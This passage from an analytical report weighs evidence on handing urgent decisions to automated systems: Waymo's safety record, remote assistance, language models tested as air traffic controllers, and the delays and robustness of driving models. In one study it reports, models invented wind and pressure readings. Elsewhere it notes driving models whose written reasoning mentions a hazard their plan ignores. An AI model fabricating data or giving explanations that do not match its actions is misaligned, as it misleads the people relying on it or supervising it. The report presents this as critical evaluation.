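Waymo has also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and tested its software in the simulations. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it cannot reveal a new kind that only a machine would cause.

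### Who draws the limits

Waymo chose its cities, none of which gets much snow, and the published comparison leaves out freeways. Analysts have also objected that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

A supporter of delegation can accept all of this, because the second premise is only that the system is safer inside its domain, and a company that avoids snow is respecting the system's limits. The objection succeeds against anyone who uses the record to argue for driverless cars in Minneapolis in January. It also means that each extension of the domain needs its own evidence, and that some of the people who judge it should work outside the company.

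California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves each company's operating domain and publishes a description of it. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, asked in January whether companies should also have to disclose later changes publicly and submit a new attestation for some of them. Waymo (2026) opposed both ideas in its reply, arguing that the department already publishes the domains and that an established operator has already shown its on-road experience. That argument is reasonable for a new neighbourhood with similar streets. But driving on freeways involves different speeds, stopping distances and places where a car can safely stop, so experience on town streets is a poor substitute for evidence from freeways.

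Tight limits also have a drawback, because outside them people keep driving themselves. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in which putting slightly safer cars on the road early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The model supports early use only if the cars are safer from the start.

There is also a selection problem, because US companies must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate their crash rates without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that files reports, and its results point the same way as Waymo's figures. But the mix does not show how often crashes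 happen, so a company could have the same proportions as Waymo and ten times as many crashes per mile.

### What the remote staff do

A driverless car can ask a person for help over a mobile connection. Companies call this remote assistance, and in February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how it works. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Aurora's staff can offer information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

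Waymo's reply to Markey describes a similar arrangement. The car sends a request to an agent when a situation is ambiguous. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle. The agent does not watch the car beforehand and returns to a common pool afterwards. The car's software keeps control throughout and can reject the advice. Waymo also has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road, but says nobody has used it outside training.

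An answer from a remote agent to a Waymo car takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's thinking time. The signal typically takes 150 milliseconds each way between a car and an agent in the United States, and 250 for agents abroad, who work in the Philippines. Waymo says it does not design these requests to help with collision avoidance, so the car makes all the fast decisions and people handle some of the slow, puzzling ones. Waymo also says the car usually resolves its question before the agent replies.

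How often the cars ask for help is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to say. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. That is roughly 706,000 minutes of work a week for 400,000 trips, or at most about 1.8 minutes per trip on average, so agents cannot be watching every ride from start to finish. But if an answer takes ten seconds, they could give about ten answers per trip, so the cars could still be asking for help frequently.

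Markey's office worries about signal delays and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This matters for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, but less for a car that does its own braking. The office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Waymo's software is supposed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, but it did not catch the agent's mistake, so its ability to refuse is not a dependable safeguard either.

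### Do the cars really act alone?

Cummings told *Physics Today* that no car is truly self-driving, because today's cars all have remote operators "babysitting them". "Babysitting" suggests constant watching, and Waymo has too few operators for that. Her research on dispatch centres supports a better version of the criticism, which is that the work has to be divided so that operators have neither too much nor too little to do.

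Her research also gives one reason to favour delegation. In a four-hour driving simulation, people's brain activity dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even though they were doing the driving. If attention fades that quickly, a driver expected to step in at the last second is a weak safeguard, and removing the driver from the urgent decision may do little harm.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together, and that the argument over autonomy misses this. Waymo can reply that its crash record already measures the combination, since the cars had remote help during those 271 million miles. That is a good reply for ordinary days, when requests for help arrive more or less independently and a small staff can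 serve a large fleet.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's human agents received many requests from its cars at once. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent and wait for the answer before proceeding. They drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). From about 5 p.m., however, the agents could not keep up with the requests. Some cars stood still at intersections, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

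If 800 cars send requests at the same moment and 70 agents each take 15 seconds to answer one, the last car in the queue waits about three minutes, and it may then meet another dark signal at the next corner.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative declined at a January hearing to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later the company disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Waymo adds that many of the stops may have had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It has since introduced an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell the cars that a district has lost power,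 which should reduce the number of requests.

The outage weakens the claim that remote help is merely an extra. Waymo told Markey that its cars may ask for help even when they can confidently proceed, but at some dark signals they waited for somebody to answer before proceeding. Cummings said in Insurance Journal that the outage shows the need to regulate how companies use remote operation. Disclosing how often cars ask for help, how long they wait and what happens when nobody answers would be a sensible start, and would reveal little about how the software works.

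Waiting was the cautious choice for the people in the cars, but it may have endangered people elsewhere. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo said it knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars by hand. Crash statistics don't include delays to fire engines caused by stationary cars.

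A metro train can stop on its own track without blocking a fire engine, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a system flying it alone needs another safe manoeuvre. Auto GCAS can act alone because one manoeuvre almost always leaves the aircraft safer. When two airliners are on converging paths, the safe manoeuvre for each depends on what the other does, so a system that acted without the pilots would have to coordinate with the other aircraft as well as decide quickly.

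## How fast and how accurate current AI is when seconds count

An AI system's output has to be correct and arrive in time, whether the system advises a person or acts alone. Most published evidence on how well current systems do this comes from air traffic control and driving. General language models still misinterpret many real radio messages and often take several seconds to process each one. Driving models can respond much faster if they don't have to give an explanation in words.

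### Reading ground-control messages

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models interpret messages between controllers and pilots. The test used 1,000 real messages recorded in March 2025 on the ground-control frequencies at Singapore's Changi airport. Each of 11 models received the text of one message at a time and had to name the type of action, such as hold, taxi or give way, and pick out details such as the call sign, taxiway or runway.

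An ordinary accuracy score treats a missed greeting and a wrong runway as equally bad. To avoid this, the researchers asked five licensed tower controllers in Beijing how much each kind of detail matters for safety. The resulting weights are 1.00 for a call sign, 0.95 for a runway, 0.90 for a taxiway, 0.30 for a radio frequency and 0.05 for a greeting. The score for a message is

score = r × (weight of the critical details the model got right ÷ weight of all critical details).

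The factor r is 1 if the model outputs the right type of action. If the type is wrong, r is 0 for a high-risk action, 0.4 for a medium-risk one and 0.8 for a low-risk one.

Suppose a controller tells Singapore 318 to give way to an Airbus coming from the right (an invented message). Giving way is a high-risk action with two critical details: the call sign, with a weight of 1.00, and the vehicle to give way to, with a weight of 0.65. A model that gets the action and the call sign right but names the wrong vehicle scores

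1 × 1.00 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 0.61.

If the model mistakes the message for a taxi instruction, it scores 0, even if the rest is right. If it gets the vehicle right but the call sign wrong, it still scores 0.65 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 0.39, although the instruction would go to the wrong aircraft. Because this scoring is generous, Chang and colleagues also report a strict score, which gives credit only if the action and every critical detail are correct.

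The best average was 0.69, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 just behind. On the strict score, GPT-5.1 came first with 0.42, so it got more than half of the messages at least partly wrong. Both Gemini models scored only about 0.25. The leading models were usually right about call signs but had more trouble with runways, gates and conditions such as "after the company traffic". Some of the weaker models found fewer than one runway in five.

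Average delays ranged from 3.4 seconds per message for GPT-4o-mini to 20.2 for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.1 took 4.0 seconds and Gemini 3 Flash took 15.9. The 1,000 messages come to about 1.2 hours of communication, or 4.3 seconds each. On a busy frequency, a system that took 16 seconds and handled one message at a time would keep falling behind. Running several copies in parallel would clear the backlog, but each answer would still take 16 seconds.

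Controllers communicate by speech, and the results were far worse when the input was audio. Chang and colleagues ran the recordings through five speech recognisers and gave the transcripts to GPT-4o-mini. Its score fell from 0.45 on clean text to 0.07 with the best recogniser, and its strict score fell from 0.16 to 0.00 with all five.

The problem is probably less severe than this collapse suggests. GPT-4o-mini is a small model that scored well below the leaders even on clean text, and a stronger one might repair a garbled call sign, especially if it had a list of the aircraft on the ground. None of the 11 models was trained for the task or saw the earlier messages that a controller would remember. The study is good evidence against putting a general-purpose model straight into a control tower, but much weaker evidence about what a specialised system could achieve.

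### Playing the controller for a whole flight

Controllers must reply to messages as well as understand them. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as the controller for an entire real flight, a tour of San Francisco Bay in a small Cessna with 36 exchanges. The researchers gave each model the pilot's words one turn at a time and compared its replies with what the human controllers had said. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six that anyone can download.

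They also varied the instructions, from a one-line description of the role to a long list of rules, prohibitions and examples. A pilot helped write the strictest versions by picking out mistakes in earlier replies. The longest list still produced the worst results, because errors built up over the conversation.

Each reply became part of the record the model received before its next turn. Once a model had answered "Roger" to a pilot who needed a clearance, another "Roger" became more likely. In one case, a model that kept repeating this mistake failed to end radar service and hand the flight to the tower at Hayward. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it handled the same turn correctly and gave the right frequency. Across all nine models, supplying the real controller's replies reversed most of the drop in performance caused by the longest instructions.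 With the three lightest sets of instructions, the models did about as well with their own earlier replies as with the controller's, so errors don't always build up this way.

A test of isolated messages, like the one at Changi, cannot reveal such a problem. The Bay test has a related weakness because the pilot's lines were fixed. A real pilot would have questioned some of the replies, which might have broken the loop but would also have taken up radio time.

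Comparing a model's reply with the human transcript is a poor way to measure safety. One of the scores, ROUGE-L, measures how many words two texts share in the same order. If the controller said "turn left heading two seven zero" and the model outputs "turn right heading two seven zero", five of the six words match and the score is 0.83, but the aircraft would turn the wrong way. A safe instruction in different words can also score badly. Ghazanfari and colleagues found that ROUGE-L ranked models in nearly the same order as a more careful assessment, but was only moderately informative about a single reply.

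Another language model, GPT-5.5, judged the replies in that assessment. It gave average marks of about 4.1 out of 5 for handling call signs and for brevity, but only about 2.1 for the correctness of the instruction. A human expert who marked 180 of the same replies was more lenient, giving 3.8 for correctness where the judge gave 2.9, but also rated correctness the weakest area. The expert could see the judge's marks, so this is not a fully independent check.

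The models scored low on correctness partly because the test gave them no radar picture, live weather or list of other traffic, so they sometimes lacked the information needed to give the right instruction. But a controller in that position would say so or ask for the information, whereas the models sometimes made up wind and pressure readings.

The models were fast enough, with median delays ranging from 0.26 seconds a turn for a small model on a local computer to 1.74 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ghazanfari and colleagues still recommend keeping current language models out of the control loop and using them to draft routine messages or support training.

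### Spotting danger at an airport without a tower

Language models do better when they only have to judge whether something is wrong. Many small airports have no controller, so pilots announce their positions to each other over a shared radio frequency. Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, gave six models a transcript of such calls and a weather report, and asked whether the situation was normal or dangerous. They generated the scenarios with GPT-4o, based them on the airport at Half Moon Bay, California, and had people with flying experience check them.

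In its best configuration, every model scored above 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance on dangerous and normal scenarios. GPT-5.4 missed none of the 63 dangerous scenarios but raised a false alarm in 10 of the 31 normal ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed two dangerous scenarios and raised two false alarms, while Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, missed one and raised two. GPT-4o raised no false alarms but missed six dangerous scenarios.

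The results are better partly because the task needs only the gist. A taxi clearance is useless if the runway is wrong, but two pilots who both report being on short final are in danger whatever their call signs. This may also be why noise mattered less. When Darrell and colleagues added noise to the synthetic audio, the results of the three open models declined only gradually.

The task was also easier than giving a warning in time, because the models read the whole transcript, including the end. In the published sample scenario, one pilot breaks off the landing because of a "traffic conflict" and the other reports a "near midair". A useful warning would have to come before those calls. When the models had to distinguish imminent danger from problems that pilots could still resolve themselves, the best score fell to 0.83, and on some types of scenario the models disagreed widely. They took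 about 2 to 7.5 seconds per scenario, which is fast enough for reviewing flights afterwards, as the researchers propose.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem at a real airport, where danger is much rarer than in the test. If one situation in 100 were dangerous (an invented figure), a model with the false-alarm rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen, about 6.5%, would raise about 64 false alarms and at most 10 real ones over 1,000 situations. The test's 63 dangerous scenarios are also far too few to establish the failure rates that a safety system needs.

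### Two agents on the trainee controllers' course

The most realistic assessment of AI as an air traffic controller tested two programs, neither of which is a language model. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the UK, worked with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute to put the programs through the practical part of its basic course for trainee controllers. One program, Hawk, follows a decision tree of rules drawn from interviews with experts, and the other, Falcon, uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient flight paths.

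Each program controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exam exercises that its developers had not seen. Instructors wrote a report on every run, and a certified assessor gave an overall grade in four areas. A trainee needs a satisfactory grade in every area to pass.

| Program and date | Areas graded satisfactory | Areas graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
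| Hawk, January 2025 | None | Safety, controlling, planning, coordination |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Both programs kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, according to the assessors' comments, so the safety grades do not mean that aircraft came too close. The assessors objected that the programs had often failed to *ensure* separation. Hawk's report lists six such failures and one unsafe clearance.

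Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft safe even if the controller never speaks to the pilots again. Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path. A prediction may show it getting above the other in time, but the two could collide if it is heavy and climbs slowly, or if the pilot responds late. To ensure separation, the controller first clears it to climb only to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, then clears it to go higher once they have passed.

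The assessors were in effect grading robustness. Counting the aircraft that came too close would have measured reliability in those particular runs, and neither program let any aircraft come too close. The habit of ensuring separation also prevents many urgent decisions from arising, because the aircraft are still safe if the radio fails or the next instruction is ten seconds late.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that can randomly vary climb rates, speeds and pilots' response times. This is meant to expose weaknesses in AI programs, since those that learn from perfectly predictable aircraft may do badly with real ones.

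The trial was small and left out radio communication, because the programs sent their instructions straight to the simulator. The instructors also did not always agree, and when at least seven of them graded the same 19 runs, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.59. But they were about as consistent when grading machines as when grading human trainees, so the grades for Hawk and Falcon are probably as meaningful as a trainee's. Hawk's progress in seven months is also encouraging, because its developers could learn from the reports what to fix. Hawk consists of rules, so they could fix it fairly directly, whereas a language model that failed the same exam would be harder to correct.

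### What a four-second delay costs

GPT-5.1 took four seconds to process a message from Changi. The distance a vehicle covers in that time is its speed multiplied by the delay:

- A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second, so it travels 56 metres.
- A car at 108 km/h travels 120 metres.
- An airliner on final approach at 140 knots covers 72 metres a second, so it travels 288 metres. On the usual three-degree path it also comes down by about 50 feet.

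Such a delay makes no difference for SMART, which plans hours ahead. But the driver in the earlier takeover example had just over five seconds before braking had to start, so a system that took four seconds to compute would leave little more than one. The pilots with the shortest collision warning had three seconds to begin their climb, so the same system's result would come a second too late.

### When the world does not wait

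Many current models generate intermediate text, called reasoning, before they answer. More reasoning usually gives better answers but takes longer. Most tests don't show the effect of this delay because nothing changes until the model responds. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) examined the problem using simple games that continue while the model reasons. Even leading models struggled, whether they answered quickly or planned at length. Combining a quick process with a slow one worked better than either alone as the games became harder and faster.

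Stronger models than those in the air traffic studies have since come out, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both, along with ten other models, on 50 tasks with deadlines. Some were games, and others were web tasks such as winning an auction before it closes. The best success rate was 44%. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 36% of the tasks.

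The same researchers also ran some of the models with the clock paused during computation. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks this way, but only 14% and 24% respectively when the clock kept running. Pausing the clock is equivalent to using an infinitely fast computer, so these two models would probably still fail about three tasks in ten however much the hardware improved.

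More reasoning helped every model when the clock was paused, but had mixed effects when it was running. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 42% to 58% when the clock was paused but fell from 16% to 8% when the clock was running. In a board game with a ten-second limit, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates and ran out of time before its first move.

Jev 1.13, a model built for quick decisions, answered in under a second but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three attempts. In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra received an image showing a gap in the road ahead and clear pavement to the right. It chose to wait one second, and the car crashed 1.3 seconds after the image.

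People had a 72% success rate on the games, compared with 31.7% for the best model. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, where participants had to take in unfamiliar rules quickly, people had a 7.3% success rate and GPT-6 Astra had 52.2%. Neither kind of task is much like flying or driving, but the results suggest that when a person and an AI work together, the person may be faster at seeing and reacting but slower when there is a lot to read.

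Some of the weakness comes from how developers train the models. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play Frogger and Snake. A version trained in games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97% of its reward when they ran at high speed. The researchers then trained the model in games that kept running, gradually sped them up and gave it new positions while it was still reasoning. In Snake at the highest speed, its average reward rose from 0.02 to 0.85. It reached 0.60 on a type of Snake task it had not practised. Both games are simple, so it is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to traffic.

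### A language model at the wheel

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four recent general models by having them drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, with a safety driver's foot over the brake. A model could request an image, then set the steering, the speed and how long the command should last. The car followed its current command while the model produced the next one, and braked if that command ran out.

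| Model | Median delay before a driving command | Best result, share of the course |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 seconds | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 seconds | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 seconds | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 seconds | 45% |

Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, after nearly five minutes. The researchers estimate that a person would need well under one minute. On that attempt, the model commanded speeds of no more than 0.8 metres a second, which is slower than walking pace. At that speed, the car covers about 4 metres during a 4.9-second delay, compared with 68 metres at 50 km/h.

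Delay was one of several causes of failure. In 8 of the 11 attempts, the model misjudged which side of a line of cones to drive on, and the car's limited steering made late corrections hard. Old information made these errors worse. Claude Fable 5.1's best attempt ended with a turn that was too gentle, which the model ordered 20 seconds after its last image. After two failures, Grok 4.6 correctly concluded that it should send each command before the previous one expired, but on its next attempt every new command still came after the car had stopped.

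Each model had only one series of up to three attempts, so the ranking could easily change. But every model responded too slowly for a public road, and a person relying on one for urgent advice would face the same delay.

### Models built for driving

Developers have made much faster systems by building models specifically for driving. Many of these combine a language model with a part that turns camera images into a path for the car. *AutoMoT* (2026) compares the delays of several. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that reasons before it chooses a path, with almost no loss of accuracy in the predicted paths. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) adds steps that base the plan more closely on what the cameras show, which take an extra 0.22 seconds. *AUGUstus* (2026) reports times with and without an explanation in words.

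| System | Delay | Distance covered at 108 km/h | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, slow mode | 10.5 seconds | 316 metres | *AutoMoT* |
| OpenEMMA | 7.7 seconds | 230 metres | *AutoMoT* |
| AUGUstus, written explanation | about 4.5 seconds | 135 metres | *AUGUstus* |
| GroundAct, with the extra steps | 1.10 seconds | 33 metres | *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* |
| AutoVLA, fast mode | 1.07 seconds | 32 metres | *AutoMoT* |
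| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.72 seconds | 22 metres | Li and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5, sped up | 0.15 seconds | 4.5 metres | Li and colleagues |
| AutoMoT, all parts in step | 0.12 seconds | 3.5 metres | *AutoMoT* |
| AUGUstus, path only, in the vehicle | 0.08 seconds | 2.5 metres | *AUGUstus* |

The developers used different computers, so the speeds in the table are not directly comparable. The table does show that speed varies widely and depends heavily on whether the system produces text.

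In an emergency on the road, an explanation from AUGUstus would come too late to help a person decide whether to approve its choice. The system can choose a path in less than a tenth of a second, but it takes about 4.5 seconds to generate a 166-token explanation, which the person then has to read. Mussi and colleagues argued that operators need to understand a decision to trust it, but AUGUstus's developers switch explanations off when speed is critical.

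Another way to save time is to split the work between two models. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), a large model interprets the scene more slowly while a much smaller network issues driving commands 20 times a second. The small network never has to wait for the large model, but it relies partly on an older interpretation. If the large model updates five times a second, that interpretation can be 0.2 seconds old or more, and a car at 108 km/h travels 6 metres in 0.2 seconds. That delay may be fine for remembering the route but not for noticing a child who has just stepped off the kerb, so the small network needs fresh images of its own.

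Laboratory tests can also underestimate delays. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of five driving models on a real vehicle's computer, with a 1.2-second deadline. Even with nothing else running, three of the five were more than 10% slower than on the same type of chip in the laboratory. With the vehicle's standard software running, three missed the deadline, mostly because display tools took up processor time. Under the conditions planned for deployment, two models missed it on computing time alone, one of them by 7 milliseconds. Two more missed it when the researchers counted the end-to-end delay, so only one of the five met it.

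## How current systems behave in unfamiliar conditions

A driving model that chooses a path in a tenth of a second on a clear day chooses one just as quickly in fog so thick that its cameras show almost nothing, but that path may be badly wrong. The model's training data largely determines how often this happens, and the danger depends partly on whether anything warns the person in the car.

### Why rare cases cause so much trouble

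Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce its average error over a large set of examples, so common cases count most. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, found that in a popular set of questions about driving scenes, "going straight" was the right answer to about 78.6% of those about the car's next move. A model can do well on such data by learning to answer "going straight" whatever the picture shows.

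Each rare case matters little on its own, but there are a great many of them. If there were a million kinds of odd event, and each kind happened once in a billion miles, a car would meet one every 1,000 miles on average. A developer with recordings of 100 million miles would have no example of about 90% of the kinds, so most of the odd events the car met would be new to the model.

A model's confidence may not reveal that an image is unfamiliar. A typical image classifier gives a score to every label it has learned, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If it has no label for an overturned lorry, it still has to divide the 100% among "car", "sign", "bridge" and the rest. "Bridge" may get 95% because the other labels fit even worse. The percentage reflects how far one label is ahead of the others, so it is a poor guide to whether the image resembles anything in the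 training data.

Conditions can be unfamiliar in several ways, which need different remedies. Fog, glare or a failed camera degrades the input, so the car needs another sensor or a lower speed. The cameras can fully record a new object or behaviour, such as a motorcycle lying on its side after a crash, but the model has no pattern to match it to. Sometimes every object is familiar but the context changes the rule. For example, more footage of red lights would not help a car respond to a police officer waving traffic through one.

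### Does the model use the picture?

Xie and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They used 15 kinds of image corruption, including snow, darkness, water on the lens and failed cameras. Most models' scores hardly changed. On questions about the car's next move, GPT-4o's average score went from 45.4 out of 100 with clean images to 44.3 with corrupted ones, while people's fell from 69.5 to 54.1.

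On multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving, GPT-4o got 59.0% right with the real pictures and 59.5% with completely black images. Random guessing would give about 33%. The questions mentioned which camera an object appeared in and where, and a model could often guess the answer from that, so a score that holds up when the images get worse is weak evidence of robustness. People, who needed the picture, got 93.3% right when it was clean.

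Qwen2-VL-72B did use the images, and its score fell from 60.0% to 23.5% when they were blacked out. This drop is in one way a better sign than GPT-4o's stability, because a model that doesn't use its camera images will perform the same in fog as in clear weather.

The models rarely mentioned that an image was bad unless the question did. When Xie and colleagues named the problem in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points for dark images and for failed cameras. Some models began to say they could not judge the object's movement from such an image. The test counts that as an error, although on a real road it would often be the most useful answer.

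Later studies have looked at models that drive as well as answer questions. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) describes controls that replace the camera frame with a grey rectangle, random noise, another frame from the same scene or a frame from a different scene, to check whether the model's chosen action changes. Without such controls, a model that gives nearly the same command every time can score well in a simulator that mostly rewards moving forward.

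The results are mixed. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which the planned path barely changed when researchers severely corrupted the images, but changed a lot when they altered the car's reported speed. In an example from *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026), the model clearly used its cameras. It slowed for a stationary vehicle in its path, and still slowed, but less, when researchers randomly removed 75% of the image data. With no image at all, it continued along its usual route towards the vehicle, whereas a person who suddenly went blind while driving would brake.

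Even a model that has detected a hazard may fail to act on it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* describes this gap in driving models that reason before choosing a path. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a dataset of rare scenarios and reports a similar mismatch. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise a car by reading its explanations, because the text may correctly mention a child by the kerb while the planned path does not account for the child.

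Scores on clean images are also a poor guide to robustness. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) compares versions of one driving model that differ in a single part. The basic version starts with a random path and refines it, and scores 86.8 on a standard driving measure. A version that picks from a fixed list of actions scores 13.5 points lower on clean images, and blurring the images lowers its score by 23.3 points more than it lowers the basic version's. Making the model four times bigger barely changes the clean score but reduces the loss from blur by 1.9 points.

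### High confidence in glare

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy and confidence of five models small enough to plausibly run in a car. The models were tested on four sets of driving questions, with artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens smears added to the images. The table shows how glare affected their answers to 1,117 questions about which objects are in a scene, how many there are and where they are.

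| Model | Accuracy, clean → glare | Gap between confidence and accuracy, clean → glare | Separation of right from wrong answers, clean → glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% → 29.5% | 49.5 → 63.4 points | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% → 29.8% | 54.7 → 63.3 points | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% → 37.2% | 29.5 → 40.4 points | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% → 45.1% | 19.1 → 21.9 points | 51.7 → 55.2 |
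| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% → 36.4% | 23.8 → 22.0 points | 61.6 → 54.9 |

If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus the calibration gap. On that assumption, Qwen3.5-9B's average confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% in glare, even though its accuracy fell by almost a third. Gemma4-E4B's average confidence was about 93% in both conditions.

The last column gives the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. At 50, the uncertainty score is no better than a coin toss at telling wrong answers from right ones. In glare, LLaVA-OneVision-7B was close to 50.

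Glare and fog affected accuracy less on questions from the French driving theory test, where general knowledge of driving helps. Accuracy changed by only a couple of points, but the separation score was between 49 and 57 for all five models even on clean images. Mammen and colleagues also tried enhancing the parts of each image most relevant to the question. This raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the theory questions by about 7 points in every condition, but lowered it on questions about distance and heading, which depend partly on information about movement that enhancing an image cannot add.

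These models have at most 10 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial model that Xie and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, is now old. The best general models of 2026 may do much better in fog, but the evidence on how they handle unfamiliar driving comes from a different kind of test, a cone course set up by Ramabadran and colleagues. The course was new to all four models they tried, none of which was built to drive a car. Two of the four improved from one attempt to the next. This shows an ability to adapt that a fixed driving network lacks, but it is less useful in an emergency, which allows only one attempt.

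### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until it has finished loading or unloading. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on.

The recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains how this happened. Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. After that, a car correctly waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the road.

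The buses were familiar and the streets had not changed, but one part of the software relied on another part, whose output was new. Moving out of the way of a bus is usually right, but the stop arm reverses that rule, and the software prioritized the wrong one.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Waymo found the cause in October and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the road over staying stopped. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

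Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo said its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. By early January, the district had counted 20 incidents in the school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

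On 12 January 2026, after the recall, a remote agent gave a Waymo car a wrong answer about a school bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the unoccupied car was the first vehicle to stop. It asked the agent, who was in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", although the weather was clear and the bus's lights were flashing. The software asked about the right thing, but it would have done better to keep waiting than to act on the answer.

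Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus while it was loading. This somewhat supports Waymo's comparison with human drivers, but a single stop is not enough to estimate rates.

### Dark traffic lights

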